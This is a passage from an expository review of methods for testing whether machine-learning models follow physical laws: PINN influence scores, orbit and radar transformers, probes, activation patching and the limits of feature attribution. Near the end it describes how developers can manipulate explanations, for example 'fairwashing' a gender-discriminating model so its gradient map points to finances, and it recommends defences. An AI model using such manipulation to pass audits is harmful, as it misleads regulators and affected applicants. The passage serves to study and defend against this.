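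The other question is whether the equation describes the real system. Answering it requires measurements or separate knowledge of the system, because a network that perfectly solves the wrong equation will still satisfy all of that equation's consequences.

However, measurements can disagree with a correct equation because they contain errors. Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, trained PINNs on a version of Burgers' equation with a known exact solution. They added data from simulations with 81, 641 or 7,121 grid points, and the coarsest simulation had the largest errors. Including the equation partly made up for poor data, but the error eventually stopped falling at a level that depended on the data's quality. With the finest simulation, the results were indistinguishable from those with exact data. A network's failure to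 fit both its data and its equation doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong.

### Tracing a prediction to its training points

*PINNfluence* (Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) uses influence functions to estimate how much each training point contributes to a prediction, without retraining the network. The loss doesn't directly control these contributions.

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ points. Adding a point $x^+$ with the same weight as the others moves the minimum slightly. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(x^+)$ gives the direction and strength of the new point's pull on the parameters. The Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how strongly the existing points resist. A prediction $f$ at place $z$ then changes by approximately

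$$f(z;\theta^+) - f(z;\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(z)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x^+).$$

For a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$, the best fit is the average of the measurements, and $H = 1$. If 99 measurements average 10 and the next one is 20, the new gradient is $10 - 20 = -10$. The formula predicts that the average will rise by 10/99, or about 0.101. It actually rises by 0.1.

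In a PINN, a training point is a place where the loss enforces the equation or a boundary condition. Its influence on a prediction is therefore the effect of enforcing the law at that place, not the physical effect of the fluid there.

### Flow past a cylinder

Naujoks and colleagues applied this to a steady flow that enters a channel on the left, passes a cylinder and leaves on the right. Each network receives a position and predicts the horizontal velocity, the vertical velocity and the pressure. The researchers trained three networks:

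- a good one, with the correct equations, 7,500 points in the fluid and 2,500 on the boundaries;
- an undertrained one, with the correct equations but only a fifth as many points;
- a wrong-equation one, with as many points as the good one but without part of the term for how moving fluid carries its own velocity along.

They designed two indicators of whether the influences make physical sense. The region indicator is the share of the total influence that comes from points on or near the cylinder, within 1.5 times its radius. The direction indicator is meant to show whether the predictions depend on what lies upstream. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is supposed to be better.

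| Prediction | Direction: good | Undertrained | Wrong equation | Region: good | Undertrained | Wrong equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Pressure | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For horizontal velocity, the undertrained network does as well on direction as the good one, and for pressure it does better, so a network that predicts badly would pass this check. The region indicator always ranks the good network first, but the order of the two faulty networks differs between pressure and velocity. Without the good network for comparison, it would be hard to tell whether 0.13 or 0.18 was too low. Naujoks and colleagues say that a good score shows only that a network doesn't fail in that one respect.

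There is also a problem with the definition of the direction indicator. The printed formula is

$$\mathrm{DI}(x_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\sum_{x_{\text{train}} > x_{\text{test}}} |\mathrm{Inf}(x_{\text{train}})|}{\sum_{x_{\text{train}}} |\mathrm{Inf}(x_{\text{train}})|},$$

where the condition in the upper sum compares horizontal positions. This adds up the influence of training points downstream of the prediction. A score of 0.80 would then mean that predictions depend mostly on points downstream, but Naujoks and colleagues take high scores to mean that the flow depends on preceding points. Either the inequality is the wrong way round, or the formula has swapped the point that exerts the influence with the point that receives it.

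The researchers' heat maps suggest that the intended reading is correct. The good network's most influential points were near the inflow, at the outflow and especially around the cylinder. In the standard version of this problem, the channel is 2.2 m long and the cylinder is 0.2 m from the inflow. If Naujoks and colleagues kept that layout, most of the channel lies downstream of the cylinder, so much of the influence on most predictions would come from upstream. But a high score would then be weaker evidence that a network had learned the direction of flow, because it could get one just by having its influential points near the left end.

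The physical expectation is only approximate. In a steady flow of this kind, pressure carries an obstacle's effect upstream as well as downstream, so the correct share isn't 1, and nobody has derived its value.

Inserting the wrong-equation network's output into the complete equations and measuring the residual is a simpler test that would probably have exposed the flaw. This test requires knowing the complete equations, but so did building the good network that made the influence scores interpretable.

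### Clinging to the starting state

A later version of *PINNfluence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers a wider range of equations. Poorly trained networks relied heavily on their starting conditions, while well-trained ones used information from the whole problem. This fits the failures described above, in which a network matches the starting state but doesn't carry the solution forward correctly.

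The finding also shows how a time-order check could be wrong. The starting state comes before everything else, so a network that depends almost entirely on it would score very well on an indicator that rewards influence from the past. A good network might score worse, because all its predictions share the same parameters, and enforcing the equation at a late time can improve the prediction at an early one. This is consistent with the law that later states can't cause earlier ones, because the law applies to the physical system and not to how training points help a network find the solution.

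### How reliable the influence scores are

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard corrections change what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence estimates for networks often match the results of actual retraining poorly. The estimates did approximate a different quantity well, and that quantity is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples.

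PINNs are small, which makes influence scores easier to calculate. Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Influence Functions for Resampling Data in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that choosing new training points by influence could improve accuracy. This gives the scores some indirect support, since scores unrelated to the network's behaviour would be unlikely to help.

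The ordinary influence formula, which estimates how the best parameters change when a data point is removed, can also predict parameters that break a model's constraints. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (Wang, Rockafellar and Ban, 2026) gives an example of a model with two parameters whose squares may add up to at most 0.5. With all three data points, the best parameters are (0.5, 0.5), exactly at the limit. After one point is removed, the best permitted parameters are about (0.63, 0.32), but the formula predicts (0.75, 0.50), whose squares add up to 0.81. The paper proposes a version of the formula that takes the limit into account.

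They name PINNs as an example of constrained learning, but the objection applies only loosely to the cylinder networks. Training penalizes these networks for violating the equations but does not strictly forbid violations, and the influence formula includes the penalty. The objection matters more if a network has to obey a law exactly. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) covers a case where a final step corrects the network's output to satisfy the constraint. It calculates every derivative through that step, so the scores describe the corrected prediction.

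### Looking for viscosity in a hidden layer

Patkhedkar and colleagues looked for physical quantities inside a PINN. Their tool, GIIT, increases all the weights of one layer by a small random percentage and records how much some feature of the output changes. It then links each physical quantity to the layer with the strongest effect. If the expected direction of the change is known from physics, the tool checks that too.

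They repeated this 100 times on a single trained network for Burgers' equation,

$$u_t + u u_x = \nu u_{xx},$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity. Within the training period, the mean squared residual was 0.00019. The tool linked viscosity to the same late layer in 69 of the 100 repetitions, but the output usually changed in the opposite direction from what an increase in viscosity should cause. Patkhedkar and colleagues conclude that a strong response doesn't establish a physically valid link.

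The wrong sign isn't good evidence that the network has learned the wrong physics. Burgers' equation determines how the velocity depends on viscosity, but not which layer of a network should represent viscosity, or whether any should. The viscosity was also fixed throughout training, so the network never had to produce solutions for other values, and training didn't require any part of it to control viscosity. The sign may simply be wrong because larger weights tend to make a network's output steeper, while more viscosity makes the flow smoother.

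The tool also linked quantities to different layers at different times. In the later part of the training period, it linked only two of the seven quantities to the same layer as over the whole period, although the residual was even smaller in that part. But for most quantities, the top layer ranked first in only 23 to 35 of the 100 repetitions. Its lead was so narrow that a change in the top layer may not mean much.

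Patkhedkar and colleagues suggest that low errors and residuals may not be enough to detect such internal changes. But the residual clearly indicated a problem when the network predicted beyond its training period. For a window half inside that period and half outside it, the residual was about 150 times as large as before, while the error had risen only from 3.9% to 5.9%. For times entirely outside the period, the error reached 32%. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence covers only two simple systems, and want to repeat the test on independently trained networks.

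### Turning the residual into an error estimate

Krasowski and colleagues take a more direct approach and use the residual to calculate how wrong the solution is. Let $u$ be the true solution, $u_\theta$ the network's output and $e = u - u_\theta$ the error. Write the equation as $\mathcal{D}[u] = 0$. If it is linear, then

$$\mathcal{D}[e] = \mathcal{D}[u] - \mathcal{D}[u_\theta] = -R.$$

The error therefore obeys the original equation with the residual as a source term. Krasowski and colleagues build the initial and boundary conditions into the network so that it satisfies them exactly, which makes the error zero at the initial time and on the boundary. A conventional solver can then calculate the error everywhere else without using the true solution.

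For the fading wave, this gives

$$e = \frac{t}{T}\sin(x - \beta t),$$

which grows from nothing to the full height of the wave. The method turns a residual that looks harmless into a map of where the solution fails and by how much. It still needs the residual on a fine enough grid, or it could miss an abrupt failure just as training did.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the method on four linear equations with known solutions, including the heat and wave equations. For well-trained networks, it estimated the network's error orders of magnitude more accurately than the usual approach, which solves the original equation on the same grid and compares the result with the network's output. One likely reason is that the numerical error from solving for a small quantity is also small, while the numerical error from solving for the whole solution can be larger than the network's own error. For untrained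 networks, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

The estimates aren't guaranteed upper limits, and the test problems were simple. The method as tested doesn't cover the cylinder flow or Burgers' equation, which are nonlinear. For those, the equation for the error contains products of the error with itself and may be as hard to solve as the original problem.

For the linear problems where it works, the error estimate seems a better test of a solution than either influence scores or links between layers and physical quantities. It is in the same units as the prediction, and developers don't have to decide what a good network's influences or layers should look like. Influence scores could still help explain why a network failed, for example by showing that it relied too much on its starting state. But the error estimate depends on having the right equation. If developers leave out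 the same term in both training and the test, the estimated error can be close to zero while the prediction is badly wrong.

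## Planetary orbits and radar signals: does the model use the law itself?

A network that forecasts orbits receives only positions as input. An attribution can therefore show which past positions the forecast depends on, but not whether the network computes the force of gravity. To find out whether networks rely on a law's variables, researchers have trained them on new tasks, read their internal activations, or altered those activations. Unlike PINNs, the networks in these studies had no physical equation in their training loss.

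### Accurate orbits and absurd forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On held-out systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

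Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To test whether the network could apply this law, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a new task) with 1% of the correct force vectors for our solar system, then had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor, even though the force always points straight at the sun.

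They also fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
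| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

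Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions well, so the search returned formulas that fit the quirks of each sample.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle was given each planet's mass. The network could hardly infer the mass from the positions, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. However, the fine-tuning data did include two correct forces from each test system, which would have been enough to work out the missing factor. A later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), includes controls with the same velocities and masses.

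Unknown masses can't explain all the failures, though. For our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be inferred from their motion. Symbolic regression then gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

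### What fine-tuning measures

The researchers' more general test is the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when a few examples leave many rules possible. The probe has three steps:

1. Create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the variables that matter under the law (here, masses, relative positions and velocities).
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
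3. Check whether the copies treat two inputs alike when those variables are similar, and differently when they are not.

If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the orbit experiment measured how alike the network treats two inputs by

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\right],$$

and compared this with the same quantity for an oracle. After fine-tuning on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

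Networks trained on the board game Othello also did badly on the probe, although nearly all the moves they predicted were legal. They tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, and knowing those moves is enough to choose a legal one.

The probe shows what a network readily learns next, which may differ from what it used to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues chose this probe because people usually adapt such networks to new tasks. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can erase the knowledge a researcher wants to measure.

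Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment to test this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal activations, to predict the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

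Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Identical masses can't explain the strange formulas in the table, because the stars in the experiment that produced them had different masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that forecast a simulated supernova badly. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140%, as expected if the networks had learned little. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, apparently because the test itself taught the networks to predict internal energy.

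Linear probes have a different weakness. They show what information the activations contain, but not whether the network uses it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The network contained a highly accurate map of the streets, but its routes got much worse when researchers repeatedly forced the taxi off course. The paper argues that neither good behaviour nor an accurate internal map settles whether and how a network models its world.

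### Networks that fit ellipses and networks that compute forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked which training choices would lead a transformer to Newton's law in *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply presented at ICML 2026. They first looked at how Vafa and colleagues' network received positions. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols' internal codes with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute accurate distances or forces.

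Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks continuous coordinates. Small errors built up during long forecasts, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and the networks then forecast better than the best networks that used bins.

What these networks encoded depended on how many past positions they could see:

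| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for the ellipse's parameters | $R^2$ for the force | Liu and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | Keplerian |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | Newtonian |

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. A Keplerian network would fit an ellipse to the past positions and then continue along it. If $a$ is half the ellipse's long axis, $e$ its eccentricity (how elongated it is) and $t_0$ the time of closest approach to the star, the position at time $t$ follows from

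$$E - e\sin E = \sqrt{\frac{GM}{a^3}}\,(t-t_0), \qquad x = a(\cos E - e), \qquad y = a\sqrt{1-e^2}\,\sin E.$$

Here $M$ is the star's mass, $E$ is an angle that tracks progress around the ellipse, and $x$ and $y$ are measured from the star along the ellipse's axes.

A Newtonian network would compute the acceleration from the current position $\mathbf r_t$ and take a small step forward:

$$\mathbf r_{t+\Delta t} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-\Delta t} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}.$$

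The two routes give the same orbit. On the ellipse, the distance from the star is $r = a(1-e\cos E)$, so the first Kepler formula gives $dE/dt = \sqrt{GM/a}\,/\,r$. Differentiating $x$ and $y$ twice with this rate gives

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -\frac{GM\,x}{r^3}, \qquad \frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = -\frac{GM\,y}{r^3},$$

which is Newton's law for a planet and a much heavier star. For example, take a circular orbit with $r = 1$ and $GM = 1$, and a planet at (1, 0). After a time step of 0.2, Kepler's route puts it at (0.9801, 0.1987) and Newton's at (0.9799, 0.1987). The small difference comes from the length of the time step and disappears as the steps get shorter.

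A network can therefore fail a test for Newtonian force without relying on a shortcut. Vafa and colleagues generated their training orbits by solving Kepler's equation and left out the attraction between planets, so the ellipse is a correct law for those systems. The difference matters if someone applies the network to planets that noticeably attract one another, because their paths aren't fixed ellipses. A calculation based on Newtonian forces can handle these planets by adding the forces between them.

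This doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' network was Keplerian, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipse parameters in their own networks, which they trained on simpler data with a single star mass. The network that saw 100 positions made more accurate forecasts than the Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation.

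The table also weakens the case that Internò and colleagues' network used force. The network that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian encoded force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, which is higher than the $R^2$ of about 0.83 that corresponds to a correlation of 0.91. With a fixed star mass, the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, so force may be fairly easy to read from any network that tracks position well.

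### Finding a quantity and showing its use

Even very simple predictions can be computed in several valid ways. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, give the example of predicting $y$ at $x = 5$ for a line through the origin and the point (2, 6). A network can compute the slope, 6/2 = 3, and multiply it by 5, or compute the ratio of the $x$ values, 5/2 = 2.5, and multiply it by 6. Both give 15, but a probe for the slope could find nothing in a network that uses the second method. The attempt to find viscosity in a layer of a PINN had a similar problem, since nothing required the network to represent viscosity in that layer.

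The opposite can happen too. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring, and considered three numerical methods the networks might use. Probes found the quantities used by all three methods in the networks' activations. The researchers then replaced activations with values reconstructed from each method's quantities alone and checked whether the network could still predict the motion. It did so far better with the quantities from the method that uses a single matrix to turn the current position and velocity into the next ones. Probes for the other two methods scored similarly on artificial activations built only from that matrix, so their original scores were probably by-products of the matrix method.

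This is considerably stronger evidence than a probe alone, although the evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. Liu and colleagues did not intervene in this way, so their probes show that the short-context network encodes force, but not that its forecasts depend on that encoding.

### A network with forces built in

Another way to settle whether a network uses forces is to design it so that it has to. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of NASA orbital data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network computed an interaction $\mathbf F_{ij}$, which the model converted into accelerations:

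$$\mathbf a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf F_{ij}, \qquad \mathbf F_{ij} = -\mathbf F_{ji}.$$

These are Newton's second and third laws. The researchers also used only the displacements between bodies, so that absolute position couldn't matter, and rotated the data randomly to reduce directional bias in the network. The network had to learn the masses $m_i$.

Symbolic regression on the small network's output recovered Newton's law of gravitation, which had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidate formulas. The formula also predicted later orbits more accurately than the network did. The learned masses had an average error of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% after the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The masses were least accurate for bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus,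 which have no moons. Vafa and colleagues' network had the same problem with planet masses.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because of what they had built in. Their design assumed a force between each pair of bodies, so they only had to find its formula from the data. Using the real solar system also favored learning forces, because moons orbit moving planets and so don't follow simple ellipses around the Sun. Their success therefore doesn't conflict with the failure of a general-purpose transformer trained on separate ellipses. Liu and colleagues assumed less, but by showing their network only the last two positions, they also built in part of Newtonian mechanics, namely that the next position depends only on those two.

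### Changing a walker's speed

The Doppler law gives researchers a simpler relationship to test. A radar wave reflected from a moving person changes frequency by

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the person's speed along the line to the radar and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026) describes a network that predicts the signal of a 5.8 GHz radar from the positions of 53 markers on a walking person. At that frequency, $\lambda$ is about 5.2 cm, so walking towards the radar at 1 m/s causes a shift of about 39 Hz. The network receives positions but no speeds.

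In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) tested whether this network internally follows the Doppler law. They split each marker's movement into a part along the line to the radar and a sideways part, then multiplied the first part by a factor $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the person approaches or recedes at 30% of the original speed, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. Under the law, the average frequency shift should also scale by $\alpha$.

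To measure this, they compared the network's average shift for each altered walk, $z_i^{(\alpha)}$, with its own average shift for the original walk, $z_i$:

$$\hat m(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,z_i^{(\alpha)}}{\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

They calculated the same slope from the Doppler law and combined the differences between the two slopes into a score, where 1 means perfect agreement. The network scored 0.988 for $\alpha$ between −1.16 and 1.16, the range of speeds that the radar can resolve. It agreed less well outside that range. They also removed all movement towards or away from the radar and varied only the sideways movement. This should cause almost no shift, and the network's response was small.

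The score tests whether the shift is proportional to speed but not whether the constant is $2/\lambda$. If the network's shifts were all half the correct size, the factor of one half would cancel out of $\hat m(\alpha)$ and the score would still be perfect. Ordinary prediction errors would reveal that mistake.

### Which parts of the radar network respond

A good score could still come from many different internal computations, so Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible. They ran the network on an original walk but replaced the activations of selected components with those from the altered walk. If the output changes as though the walk itself had changed, those components are enough to produce the response. The team then replaced the activations of all the other components to see whether the response could occur without the selected ones.

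Patching nine of the network's 18 components recovered 91% of the score. When the researchers patched only the other nine, the score fell to about −2.5. A network that ignored the change in speed would score roughly −2, so the other nine contributed almost nothing on their own. Activations from unrelated altered walks worked much worse than the matching ones, which suggests the effect didn't come merely from disturbing those components.

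Seven of the nine components belong to the part of the network that combines information across time. Speed was almost impossible to read from the signal entering that part ($R^2$ = 0.02), and no single attention head (a unit that selects which moments to draw on) encoded it well. But a linear probe on the nine components' attention heads together reached an $R^2$ of 0.76. Changing which moments the heads selected did more to reproduce the response than changing the information they passed on. One important head concentrated on early moments and another on late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network estimates speed by comparing distances at different times, with a time gap that depends on the person's speed.

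This interpretation is plausible, but here too there is more than one valid way to calculate the answer. A reflected wave's phase is $\phi = 4\pi r/\lambda$, where $r$ is the distance to the radar, and its frequency shift is, apart from the sign, $\frac{1}{2\pi}\frac{d\phi}{dt} = 2v/\lambda$. A network could therefore calculate the shift from changes in phase without representing speed as a separate quantity. Chen and colleagues patched whole components or their attention patterns, not just the encoding of speed, so their experiments identify where the response arises more clearly than they identify which variable the network uses.

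They list four gaps in earlier methods and say that they close the first two but only lay the groundwork for the others:

| Gap in earlier methods | What *LAWFUL* provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring agreement with a law across a continuous range of altered states | A score covering a range of speeds | Changes to the movement itself, or to only part of the body |
| Testing whether the identified components work wherever the law holds | A comparison across all speeds that the radar can resolve | Why the nine components follow the law less well when the direction reverses |
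| Verifying that the network internally enforces what the law forbids | A test showing that sideways movement has little effect on the output | Which components enforce this, and how |
| Measuring how a physical quantity passes through the network | Probes for speed and separate patching of attention patterns | How each component receives, changes and passes on the speed signal |

Even for the first two gaps, the demonstration covers only one linear law in one network with 3.2 million parameters. It also reduces each radar signal to its average frequency, so other components might be responsible for finer details, such as the separate movements of the arms and legs.

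## When the check gives the wrong verdict

The cases so far differ in how much the law determines in advance, from a rough outline of the lungs to a separate gradient for every grid point in a fluid.

| Case | Type of law | Precision of the reference | Caught | Missed or misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented binding rules | Location: which atoms count | Exact | Networks with near-perfect test results that hadn't learned the rule | A flawed network with a perfect attribution score |
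| Chest X-rays | Location: which tissue counts | Rough outlines | Reliance on side markers and image edges | Shortcuts inside the right tissue |
| Heart recordings | Location: which part of the heartbeat counts | Segments marked by cardiologists | Disagreement between explanation methods | Whether the networks use the ST segment |
| Patient records | Sign and time order | Direction only, or recorded times | Asthma lowering the risk of death; sepsis scores that come too late | Antibiotic orders, which precede the label but follow the doctor's suspicion |
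| Simulated fluids | Size and sign of each sensitivity | Nearly exact for small changes | Accurate forecasts with wrong gradients | Sound networks, if the reference belongs to another family of methods |
| Weather and El Niño | Another model's sensitivities, known precursors, wind balance | Approximate | A disturbance that stayed in place; winds that don't fit the pressure | Whether a mismatch comes from the network or from the other model |
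| PINNs | Differential equation | Exact, but already used in training | Predictions beyond the training period | A slowly fading wave with a tiny residual |
| Orbits and radar | Functional form | Exact formula | An orbit network with absurd forces | Networks that use another valid method, such as fitting ellipses |

The errors in the last column have three main causes: the explanation describes the model incorrectly, the law doesn't apply to the prediction task, or the shortcut is consistent with the law.

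### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

An explanation can't be faithful if it stays the same when the network changes completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

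Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, but guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp boundaries and needs no trained network. This helps explain why two of the X-ray studies found that guided backpropagation highlights artefacts the network does not use, since a printed hospital tag is full of sharp edges.

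After the top layers were randomized, the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and input times gradient soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible much longer. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape remains in the map. A location check that ignores signs could therefore pass a network with random weights.

A method can also look good because the test is easy. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that evaluations are too optimistic if the informative features also attract high scores for structural reasons. In the heart recordings, for example, most methods did well only when the sign of disease was in the tallest wave.

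An obvious precaution is to use several methods and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, consider such agreement necessary but point out that all the methods may be wrong together. They add a second requirement, that each method explain similar models and predictions similarly and different ones differently. Guided backpropagation fails the latter part of this requirement. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that they don't know how strongly meeting both requirements correlates with correct explanations.

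### What a score cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The limit applies even when the software computes every score correctly. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if it treats each input separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of the individual inputs.

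Suppose that someone wants to choose between two descriptions of how the output depends on one input near the case at hand, for example that it stays constant or that it rises. For any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting the first description when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Deciding by coin toss gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1.

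The theorem needs two assumptions:

- the input can vary continuously around the case at hand, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question;
- the possible models include ones that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it, as ordinary neural networks can be.

For a model with one input, where the case is $x = 1$ and the baseline is $x = 0$, completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the model does near $x = 1$.

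| Model | Behaviour near $x = 1$ | $f(1)$ | $f(0)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Falls steeply as $x$ rises | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B behave differently but get the same score, while A and C behave identically near 1 but get different scores. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because an input that the model uses separately from the others must get the same score as in a one-input model.

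This is a worst case, and explanations of trained networks might be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores showed which inputs affected the output locally, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, while most law checks use whole regions, where the errors may partly cancel out.

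The theorem is also less damaging to checks of laws that forbid any dependence on a particular input. Integrated gradients always give a score of zero to an input that the model doesn't use at all. If the law forbids any dependence on mass, a clearly nonzero score for mass therefore proves a violation somewhere between the baseline and the input. A model that violates the law can still get a score of zero, as in the falling-body example with a baseline of equal mass. An image network usually depends at least slightly on every pixel, so researchers have to judge which scores are large enough to matter, and the guarantee doesn't help with that.

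Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in ten watermark pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output can't change faster than its input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The audit of COVID-19 detectors avoided most of these runs by using heat maps to choose a feature to test, the side marker, before editing any images.

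### The same predictions with a different explanation

A developer can also change an explanation on purpose to pass a check. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter its heat map while the network's output stays the same. The paper attributes this to the strong curvature of the network's function, and smoothing the explanation made it much harder to manipulate.

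Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, changed the model instead. They proved that for any classifier, there is another that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but has a gradient map close to almost any map one chooses. A bank could use this to make a model that discriminates by gender appear to rely on applicants' finances. The proof assumes that real data fill only a thin slice of all possible inputs. The training data then determine how the output changes along the slice but not in other directions, where most of the gradient lies.

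Ordinary training has the same freedom to arrive at a misleading gradient, as the height-only and mass-only models of falling bodies show.

Anders and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the explanation that points along the data, which is much harder to manipulate. This can remove information that a law check needs. In the recorded drops, height and mass rise together, and the predictions of all the models that fit the data change equally fast in that direction. The models' corrected explanations would be identical, so the check could no longer tell the mass-only model from the sound one.

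Sarpong and Commey describe a related weakness of LIME and a common version of SHAP. Both methods run the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, so if the model behaves differently on those, its behavior on real cases can stay hidden. A regulator who asks a company for explanations should be more cautious than a researcher checking their own model, because the company gains from passing the check.

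### Useful inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome

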